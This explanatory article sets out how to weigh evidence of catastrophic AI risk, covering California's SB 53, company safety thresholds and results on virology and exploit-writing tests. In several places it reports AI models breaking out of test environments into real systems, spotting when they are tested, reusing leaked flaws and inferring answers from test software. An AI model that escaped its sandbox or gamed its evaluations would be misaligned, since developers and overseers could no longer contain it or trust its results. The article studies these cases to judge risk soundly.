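# How to tell real growth in catastrophic AI risk from hype

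## What counts as a catastrophe, and what an indicator can show

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI will contribute to deaths or damage on a very large scale. Most of the debate concerns weapons that people might build with AI help, especially biological ones, highly destructive cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set, in ways they did not intend and cannot promptly stop. Evidence about these dangers comes from test scores, experiments, incident reports, company announcements and personal warnings. Headlines overstate what much of this evidence proves, whether they are alarming or reassuring.

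On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon set off a public dispute with a warning on X, where he announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent about three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, and he wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task.) *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

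Some people warn that AI could kill everyone, possibly within a few years. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" this. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger agreed with him and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

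The sceptics accept that AI does harm but doubt that it will cause human extinction. Gary Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that he had never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligent machine with a motive would go on to annihilate the whole species. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball objected more to the framing than to the numbers. He argued that the industry has long set the terms of the debate and that journalists assume whoever builds the technology must know best.

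The two camps contradict each other less than the coverage implied. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race, not fake. He told a reporter for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would. Marcus thought Coxon was well placed to report what people inside the companies think, but poorly placed to predict human extinction. A month later, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reported Marcus's own warning that AI would lead to deaths. His views are consistent, because "AI will kill people", "AI could cause a catastrophe" and "AI could kill everyone by 2030" are different claims, and evidence for one may give very little support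 to the next.

### Catastrophic harm

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets numerical thresholds for the middle claim. It was the first American statute on the safety of the most advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers "frontier" models, which are general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage.

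The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Summaries tend to omit that both the conduct and the size of the harm must qualify. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents the two as alternatives, which would make any escape from control a catastrophic risk by itself. Under the statute, an escape counts only if it threatens harm of the stated size.

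The cut-off is arguable. An earlier version of the bill set the casualty figure at more than 100, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The conditions on conduct also seem to exclude a $5 billion attack in which a criminal gang used AI at every step but kept a person in charge throughout. A campaign of fifty separate attacks that each caused $100 million in damage would seem to fall outside the definition too. A looser definition works better for judging evidence. In this definition, catastrophic harm is harm on the scale of mass deaths or billions of dollars of damage from one event or campaign, and the exact cut-off varies by law and framework.

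A looser definition should still keep SB 53's exclusion of risks from information that people could find, in substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI model. A chatbot that recites a public textbook adds nothing to the danger, even if the transcript looks alarming.

Extinction is the far end of this scale. A disaster that killed 100,000 people would exceed California's cut-off two thousand times over, yet more than 99.99 percent of humanity would survive. Refuting the extinction claim therefore has almost no bearing on whether AI could cause a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. It would also take far more to show that AI could end the species than to show that it could help with a deadly attack.

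### The risk pathway

A risk pathway is the chain of steps by which a clever model could lead to a catastrophe. An indicator is something measurable that should change if one of those steps has become easier or more common.

| Link | What has to be true | An indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model can do a task on which the harm depends | Its score on that task beside the scores of human experts |
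| Access | People who might do harm can use such a model without effective safeguards | The delay before a model of equal ability appears with downloadable parameters |
| Intent | Someone wants to cause mass harm and turns to AI for it | The number of users whom developers catch seeking such help |
| Execution | The attempt works outside the test setting | Confirmed attacks in which AI did work the attackers could not have done |
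| Failure of defences | Nobody detects, blocks or contains the attempt in time | The time defenders need to fix a software flaw, against the time attackers need to exploit it |
| Harm | People die or losses mount | Deaths and losses from such events, compared with earlier years |

The table fits misuse best. Loss of control doesn't require a human to intend harm, so the model's tendency to act against its instructions takes the place of human intent in the table.

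For any one would-be attacker, the chance of reaching the end of the chain is the product of the chances at each link, given that the earlier links hold, so it can't exceed the smallest of those chances. If defences stop 99 attempts in 100, a more capable model can't raise that attacker's chance above 1 in 100 as long as the defences remain as effective. But the links are not independent. A more capable model may also make execution easier, lead people to try who never would have before, and find ways past the defences. Even if each attempt has only a small chance of success, more attempts make it more likely that one will succeed.

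Indicators at the start of the chain give more warning but weaker proof. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the fullest survey of the field, describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities present in real software. This is a capability result, and it came well before any catastrophe. Defenders also look for vulnerabilities so they can repair them, and Bengio and colleagues judged it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. One would expect the same 77 percent whether the world was heading for disastrous cyberattacks or much safer software. In biology, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Bengio and colleagues found it hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting and handling physical materials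 still holds novices back. Four links stood between the test result and any deaths, and for most of them there was little evidence either way.

At the other end of the chain, an AI-assisted attack that killed ten thousand people would be strong proof of the risk but would come too late to serve as a warning, and investigators might still argue about how much the AI had contributed. Events in the middle of the chain can provide good evidence while there is still time to act. In the summer of 2026, as Huamani recounted, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A real intrusion is stronger evidence than a test score because the model has actually done the thing outside the test. These intrusions were still well short of catastrophe. Both companies paused some evaluations and added monitoring,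 and the later steps in the chain did not follow.

### Hype, base rates and the likelihood ratio

Hype is a claim stronger than its evidence. It can overstate or understate the risk, and it can turn out to be true. Coxon's statement about what his colleagues believe was well supported, since he had worked among them and Hubinger confirmed it within a day. The same posts are hype if they are offered as proof that extinction is likely this decade, because he didn't explain how it would happen.

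"There is no risk" can be hype as well. The title of Marcus's essay is a flat prediction that AI will not kill all humans by 2030. The essay underneath argues that machines are not yet superintelligent, are not trying to take over, and have no demonstrated route to killing everyone. Those are good reasons for a low probability, but they do not amount to a guarantee, and Marcus himself insists on the many other risks. The computer scientist Senén Barro kept closer to what he could support. In SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), he said that there was at present no basis for claiming "that we are on the brink of an existential risk", and in the next breath that cybersecurity was a real worry. (Motive is a separate matter. The argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) could be right about why companies welcome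 such warnings and leave the danger exactly where it was.)

How much a warning like Coxon's should change anyone's mind depends partly on the base rate, which is how often an event happens without the cause under study. Warnings of this sort are common. Ball traced them back to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembered hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. Another safety researcher had left Anthropic earlier in 2026 with a statement that the world was in peril, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* quoted a commentator who called the AI safety resignation letter "a distinct literary genre". Warnings can also raise incident counts. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries,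 runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that has an entry for Coxon's resignation, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), so the number of such entries could rise even in a year when AI hurt nobody.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying this ratio by the odds given to the claim before seeing the evidence gives the updated odds.

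Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years. Suppose also that the probability of some researcher quitting a leading company with a dire public warning in any given year is 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false, because worried people work at these companies in either case. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives odds of 1.06 to 9, which raises the estimate from 10 percent to 10.5. A warning that is about equally likely whether or not the danger is real has a ratio near 1 and should barely change anyone's estimate. A finding with a probability of 0.60 if the claim is true and 0.06 if it is false has a ratio of 10, and would raise the same person's estimate from 10 percent to about 53.

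A ratio always applies to a particular claim. For "senior people at Anthropic fear extinction", Coxon's posts together with Hubinger's reply have a very high ratio, since they would be surprising if the claim were false. Whether that fear is evidence of danger depends on where it comes from. Axios's reporters argued that it would be reckless to ignore insiders, because they see models the public has not seen. That is a fair point if the fear grew out of what the insiders saw, but an outsider can learn very little from it if they already held it when they were hired. The reporters also conceded that the warnings were too vague to "validate or appraise".

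Specific observations are more useful because others can check them. Coxon, for example, told Axios that models now detect when somebody is testing them, and called this "just a daily fact" of the work. Bengio and colleagues had reported months earlier that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. This ability makes reassuring test results weaker evidence, because a model that detects a test may not show what it can do.

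The absence of an expected event is also evidence. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that sixty years without the runaway self-improvement that the mathematician I. J. Good imagined in 1965 should make people more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe. This is a reason for more scepticism, but most of those years add little to it, because no machine came anywhere near being able to redesign itself, and believers and doubters alike would have predicted that nothing would happen. Only the last few years can help show which side is right, and El Louadi's account stops in November 2025, when he could still describe the leading models as "narrow". Within a year, OpenAI announced that it had used AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and mathematicians accused it of plagiarism, SMC Spain reported.

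A period without catastrophes is even weaker evidence of safety when catastrophes are rare. If AI-enabled catastrophes struck at random once every twenty years on average, the chance of five years without one would be about 0.78. If they never struck, it would be 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.78, which makes five quiet years slightly reassuring. Treating them as proof of safety overstates weak evidence, as does treating a resignation letter as proof of doom.

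### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the problem this creates for governments the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their effects is slow to arrive and hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to the danger the data would have shown. The dilemma arises because the early evidence consists of capability results, most of which will never lead to a catastrophe, and certainty comes only at the last link in the pathway.

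Delay can do harm, but so can early evidence that turns out to be a false alarm, because it takes attention away from other problems. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) argued in *AI going rogue?* that speculation about the worst possible outcome gets in the way of regulating the harms AI already does, and that regulators should look at how institutions actually use AI.

The dilemma is milder where a mistake is easy to undo. A developer that adds safeguards to a model because it cannot rule out a danger, as several did in 2025, can relax them when better evidence comes in. California's SB 53 also allows for error, by requiring the state's Department of Technology to review each year, from 2027, whether the law's definition of a frontier model still fits the technology. The dilemma is harder with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their developers cannot recall them, and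 users can strip out the safeguards more easily than with a model that stays on a company's servers. If a dangerous ability comes to light a month after such a release, the new evidence comes too late to affect the decision to release the model.

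## State the claim and set the threshold before looking at the evidence

No experiment could refute the claim that "AI can help make bioweapons". It would be true if a chatbot explained one page of a microbiology textbook to a terrorist, and if a test found no effect, a believer could always say that a better model or a more skilled user would produce one. The claim that chatbots add nothing to a web search is just as hard to refute, because a doubter can call any help trivial. Either claim becomes testable once someone specifies five things before seeing results: the actor, the task, the comparison, the size of change that would matter, and the date.

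### From a warning to a claim

The claim should first specify the actor, because a virologist and a teenager need different kinds of help. Suppose the worry is about science graduates who have never worked in a wet lab (a laboratory where people handle physical biological materials). Nobody can ask volunteers to make a weapon, so the task has to be a stand-in, such as a fixed set of ordinary procedures that use harmless material but require similar skills. The comparison group is similar graduates who have the internet but no AI. With invented numbers, the claim might be that at least 20 percent of graduates using the best model on public sale on 30 June 2027 will finish the procedures within eight weeks, and that their completion rate will be at least twice that of the internet-only group.

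This claim is true if 24 percent of novices finish with AI and 10 percent finish without it. It is false if the figures are 24 and 20 percent, even though a headline could still report that a quarter of novices succeeded with a chatbot. It is also false if the figures are 2 and 0.5 percent, even though a headline could call that a fourfold increase.

The choice of comparison can change the answer. Suppose 24 percent finish with AI, 20 percent with the internet and 5 percent with only a printed manual. AI users then do nearly five times as well as people with the manual, but only 1.2 times as well as people with the internet. The comparison must also stay the same from year to year. Suppose the internet-only rate is 10 percent and each of five successive models raises success by a fifth over the model before it. No single release looks alarming when compared with the previous one, but the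 fifth model brings the rate to about 25 percent.

How large a change matters depends on the decision. A company can add a filter on the basis of a small effect, while a government deciding whether to ban a class of models needs a larger one. Including a date in the claim prevents people from postponing "soon" indefinitely, and prevents a sceptic from using a test of a 2024 model to dismiss a claim about a 2027 model. Experts can also forecast the result before the trial begins, which makes it harder for anyone to claim afterwards that they expected it.

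Even a clear yes would settle only the first link in the risk pathway, capability.

### Capability levels and alert thresholds

AI developers attempt something similar in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Most of these frameworks contain capability levels, which describe the abilities that would make stronger safeguards necessary for a model. Each level is a threshold, a result fixed in advance that should trigger a conclusion or an action.

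A developer can't have novices build weapons to test whether its model helps them, so it relies on capability evaluations, which are tests on set tasks. It also has to allow for models improving between rounds of testing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does this with "early warning evaluations" that have an "alert threshold" designed to be crossed before a model reaches the dangerous level.

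Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous at about 80 percent on some test and that models gain at most 15 points between rounds. An alert set at 80 might go off only after the model had become dangerous. With an alert at 60, a model that scores just under 60 in one round will score below 75 in the next, so the developer is warned before the model reaches 80. When an alert goes off, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level and draws up a response.

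OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly uses "indicative thresholds" on automated tests. An internal group of company leaders weighs a high score with other evidence and can order deeper studies, including work in wet labs. Testers try to elicit a model's best performance, and OpenAI treats the result of any one round as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The table compares these two frameworks with the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying it to a new model in September 2026.

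| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | The model can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use known kinds of weapon. At a higher level, it can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts in developing new ones. | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Critical: it enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the whole process without people. | It gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". A lower, "tracked" level covers significant harm. |
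| Cyber | No separate level | High: it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: it finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. | It gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale. |
| Loss of control | Systems with wide access and a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier. | No level of its own. The nearest is self-improvement, which is Critical when AI research is fully automated. | Tracked level: "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". |

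Anthropic's upper level for biology comes closest to passing the five-part test. The actor is a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The task is to design and deploy a new biological agent with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the change is that the team no longer needs a kind of specialist of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. The level needs no date, because Anthropic can apply it to each new model. OpenAI's High level for biology also has an actor, a task and a comparison (the tools available in 2021), but OpenAI doesn't say how much counts as "meaningful".

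These comparisons differ between companies. Google DeepMind compares against a world without generative AI, OpenAI against 2021 and Anthropic, for new weapons, against 2023. The same model could therefore look like a larger step under one framework than under another. The amount of harm that counts also differs. An attack that killed 500 people would be large enough to count under California's SB 53 but not under OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

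Google DeepMind's level for loss of control depends on what the company can rule out. This kind of threshold is reached earlier than one that requires proof of an ability. That is sensible for a precaution, but news reports can easily misstate "cannot rule out the ability" as "has the ability".

### The December 2025 assessment

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The team works at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, and used 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores are not due only to an impossible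 standard.

The scores measure written commitments, so a company would score well for strong promises even if it broke them, and badly for a thin document even if its practices were good. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged this. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for numerical thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues singled out "meaningful uplift" as a phrase that companies left undefined. (Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with other resources.) No company stated what probability of severe harm it would accept or set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

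Ten of the twelve companies also scored 10 percent or less for monitoring anything beyond their own models' abilities. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to track outside conditions, including what attackers can do and how much it costs to get dangerous performance out of a model. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50 percent, because it considers "model independent information". Meta scored 25 percent for recognising that money might become less of an obstacle to misuse.

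This criticism matters more than the overall scores. A model's test results can stay the same while a criminal group learns to use it better, or while the price of running it falls by 90%. Capability thresholds cover the first step in the risk pathway, so changes at later steps will not trigger them.

### How thresholds fail

Vague wording lets two people read the same result and reach opposite conclusions. If a trial found that AI raised novices' success from 10 to 13 percent, a company could deny that the gain was "meaningful" while a critic insisted that it was. Even OpenAI's Critical level for cyber, which is fairly concrete, requires exploits in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that a new model, Astra, had met that level. The evidence included test scores and working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI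 took the cautious reading, but a company that wanted the opposite answer could have argued that two systems are not "many".

Developers can also move a threshold when a model gets close to it. The clearest case in the SaferAI assessment is xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds.

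Anthropic's revisions are better documented and harder to judge. In March 2025 the company set one threshold at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, because AI that improves AI could bring on other dangers faster. Anthropic (2026) announced in its policy change log on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy.

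The current version has no entry-level threshold. Anthropic now counts research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

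In July 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold again so that steady or slowing AI progress would not meet it, even if that progress was far faster than it would be without AI tools. Its reason was that the threshold exists to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend gives grounds to expect more of the same. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

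That reason is coherent, but the revised threshold has a gap. AI could do most of Anthropic's research without crossing it, as long as the overall pace held steady and models couldn't replace the entire research staff. Anthropic did not use the change to avoid scrutiny of Opus 4.6, though. It had already judged the model under the old wording, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, even though the old policy didn't require one for a model below the threshold. Anthropic's admission that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out was probably better evidence of growing capability than its official finding that the model had not crossed the threshold.

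A company can have good reasons to change an alert threshold. Google DeepMind may update one after a model reaches it, provided the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level. Correcting an alert that was too cautious is ordinary calibration. Outsiders can distinguish this from changing the threshold to suit the result only if the company publishes the old threshold, the model's score and its reasons for the change.

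A test can also saturate, meaning that models score so high that it no longer separates them. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. A threshold based only on the first test could not have detected further improvement in the next model.

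Finally, a company can set a threshold without committing itself to a clear response. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight companies with conditions for halting development, but Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50 percent for the clarity of its commitment to stop. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Anthropic's first policy was firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed the company to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next level. The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

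OpenAI has a similar escape clause. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework, unlike that summary, also requires OpenAI to announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even with these conditions, OpenAI's standard could weaken if its competitors lowered theirs.

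OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits it to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had objected that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to such a model. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and that it was pausing Astra work that did not meet new security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in one kind of training, prompted partly by an earlier intrusion by OpenAI's models into another company's systems. Some Astra training continued under stricter controls.

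On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release two days later. The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did, and the delays were real. But nobody could have predicted from the framework how much development would stop or for how long, and OpenAI set out what the safeguards had to achieve in the same announcement that declared them sufficient.

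### The case for fixing thresholds in advance, and its limits

People find it easy to reinterpret a result they already know. Suppose a company runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Someone who picks a test after seeing the results can usually find one that supports the conclusion they want, whether alarming or reassuring. Choosing the test and the threshold beforehand prevents this.

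Setting thresholds in advance also gives outsiders something to check. OpenAI defined its Critical level for cyber sixteen months before it suspected that Astra had reached that level, so it cannot have written the definition to make Astra look impressive. And without the draft that made xAI's thresholds public, outsiders could not have seen that xAI had dropped them.

The main objection is that developers set thresholds only for what they can measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework applies only to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". Measurability is one of OpenAI's five conditions for giving a danger its own thresholds. OpenAI has set none for an AI's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, because it considers its account of that danger too immature. Most of the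 twelve companies in the SaferAI assessment scored near zero on searching for dangers they had not already listed.

In October 2024, Anthropic gave a related reason for no longer relying on tests specified in advance. It wrote that such tests "may miss emerging risks" or may be too cautious. Its staff now have to use all the evidence to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold. This approach can account for surprises, but it restores some of the discretion that advance thresholds remove, and Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

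The objection is stronger against fixed tests than against fixed claims. A developer can fix the actor, the task, the comparison, the size of change and the response in advance, and still replace a test that has stopped working, as long as it reports the old result beside the new one. Dangers that nobody has defined are a harder problem, because a company's announcement that a model has crossed no threshold covers only the dangers for which it has written thresholds. OpenAI has none for nuclear weapons, because it concluded that nobody can fully study their development without classified information.

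## Read a capability test

A score on a capability evaluation describes how one version of a model performed on one set of tasks under one set of rules. A longer time limit or a different way of counting refusals can move the same model across a threshold. Two widely quoted tests, one in biology and one in cybersecurity, show how much the rules matter.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, runs the Virology Capabilities Test. The test's 322 questions concern practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as why an experiment failed. They cover methods with both peaceful and harmful uses but leave out overtly hazardous material. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. To get credit, the test taker must select every true statement and no false ones.

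OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, reports that 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on the test. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts. A year later, GPT-5.5 beat every expert who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro already had, so the share of experts beaten can't rise any further.

The scores have kept rising. The table draws on TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, which tracks published results; OpenAI's system card; and SecureBio's reports, including *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

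| Model | Date | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | TakeoverBench |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% | TakeoverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | TakeoverBench |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 54% | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 58% | OpenAI, from SecureBio's testing |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 61% | SecureBio |

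The latest score is nearly three times the experts' average, but the all-or-nothing marking exaggerates the gap. Suppose every question had seven statements and an expert judged each one correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The expert would get the whole question right only 21 percent of the time (0.8^7). On the same assumptions, a model that scores 61 percent judges about 93 percent of the statements correctly, which is still a real advantage over the expert's 80 percent.

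The human baseline is also less precise than it looks. SecureBio often gives its experts only some of the questions. On another of its tests, the one person who outscored GPT-5.5 had answered only two questions. OpenAI sets the threshold on a laboratory troubleshooting test at the 80th percentile of 12 scientists' scores, so it depends on the scores of two or three people.

The results show that current models diagnose written laboratory problems better than the specialists who took the test. Nobody handles samples in the test, so only a trial with people in a laboratory can show whether the models' advice helps them do the work. Not every biology score has risen, either. GPT-6.2 Astra gained about three points on the virology test over GPT-6 Astra but did worse on molecular biology and on very specialised knowledge, and SecureBio saw no "distinct step change".

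### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from real software flaws: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The AI agent is given the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It has to turn these into an exploit, a working attack that runs code the target should not allow. To prove it succeeded, the agent retrieves a secret value from a protected part of the system. A second AI agent then checks that it used the flaw it was given.

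In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17.5 percent) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13.4 percent). Each had one attempt per task, of up to two hours. The developers' safeguards and the standard defences that make flaws in real software harder to exploit were both off. Other ways of counting the same agents' work give quite different figures.

| What counts as success | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
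|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the given flaw | 157 (17.5%) | 120 (13.4%) |
| Getting in through any flaw | 226 (25.2%) | 210 (23.4%) |
| Exploiting the given flaw with standard defences on | 45 (5.0%) | 21 (2.3%) |

For the last row, Wang and colleagues reran only the tasks each agent had already solved. They also tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's ordinary safeguards on, and it made no progress towards an exploit on any task. In 88 percent of cases, the safeguards stopped it before its first action.

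Mythos Preview started with a known flaw in a weakened target, so its 17.5 percent success rate is not the chance that it can break into a given computer. The 82.5 percent failure rate doesn't measure safety either. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and nobody knows how many. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours per task instead of two, it kept solving more tasks with no clear plateau, and all the models' runs together solved 239 tasks. An attacker can also pick the most promising flaw.

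Later scores are much higher. OpenAI reported 42.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and 30.3 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test had changed since GPT-5.5 scored 13.4 percent four months before Astra, so the higher score doesn't show that the ability tripled. OpenAI used a revised version with 869 tasks that limits how much text a model can produce and sets no time limit. It also keeps the agent offline, which makes it harder to cheat or to break out of the test environment, as OpenAI's models had done during earlier testing. The comparison between Sol and Astra is sounder and shows a gain of about 105 tasks.

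### Effort, refusals and leaked answers

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 ExploitGym tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Wang and colleagues read the newer model's records and found that it often stopped early because it had concluded that the flaw was not exploitable. It spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Its lower score may therefore reflect stopping too soon rather than a loss of ability.

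How a test scores refusals can change its result. OpenAI has an unpublished test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge people normally pick up in a laboratory, with a threshold of 80 percent. GPT-6 Astra's results work out to 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers. If those 16 count as wrong, the model scores 63 percent and passes as safe because it is below the threshold. Leaving them out gives 86 percent and counting them as right gives 90, both above the threshold. OpenAI counts them as right to get a cautious upper bound. That makes sense when testing ability, since a user who got past the refusals would presumably have the knowledge behind them.

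A refusal test measures how often a model declines dangerous requests, which is separate from what it knows. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, without OpenAI's separate biology filters, on a task that involves evading the checks on DNA orders. It refused only 2.1 percent of requests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The update made the model safer to release, but the higher refusal rate doesn't show that the model knew any less.

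Leaked answers raise scores, and they may explain part of GPT-6 Astra's 100 percent on ExploitBench. OpenAI found that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one to get in. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the 100 percent with the 39.0 percent Astra scored on the version that OpenAI rebuilt from newer flaws.

The 61-point difference may reflect more than leakage. The original test takes the best result from five attempts and gives partial credit, while OpenAI describes results on the rebuilt test by how often the model achieved full control. The newer flaws may also be harder. Memory can't explain everything Astra did, because it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the rebuilt test.

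Sometimes a test contains clues to the answer. OpenAI retired a biology test in which the model had to pick out the protein that would bind its target, without knowing that only one would. Some early versions of its models worked that out from the name of a setting in the test software.

### What a low score can rule out

Some abilities are necessary for a catastrophe but not sufficient. Anyone making a biological weapon will have to deal with failed experiments, so a model that can't troubleshoot experiments can't help with that part. A low score on a good troubleshooting test is therefore reassuring if the testers tried hard to get a high one. A high score doesn't show whether a novice could follow the advice, obtain the materials and avoid detection.

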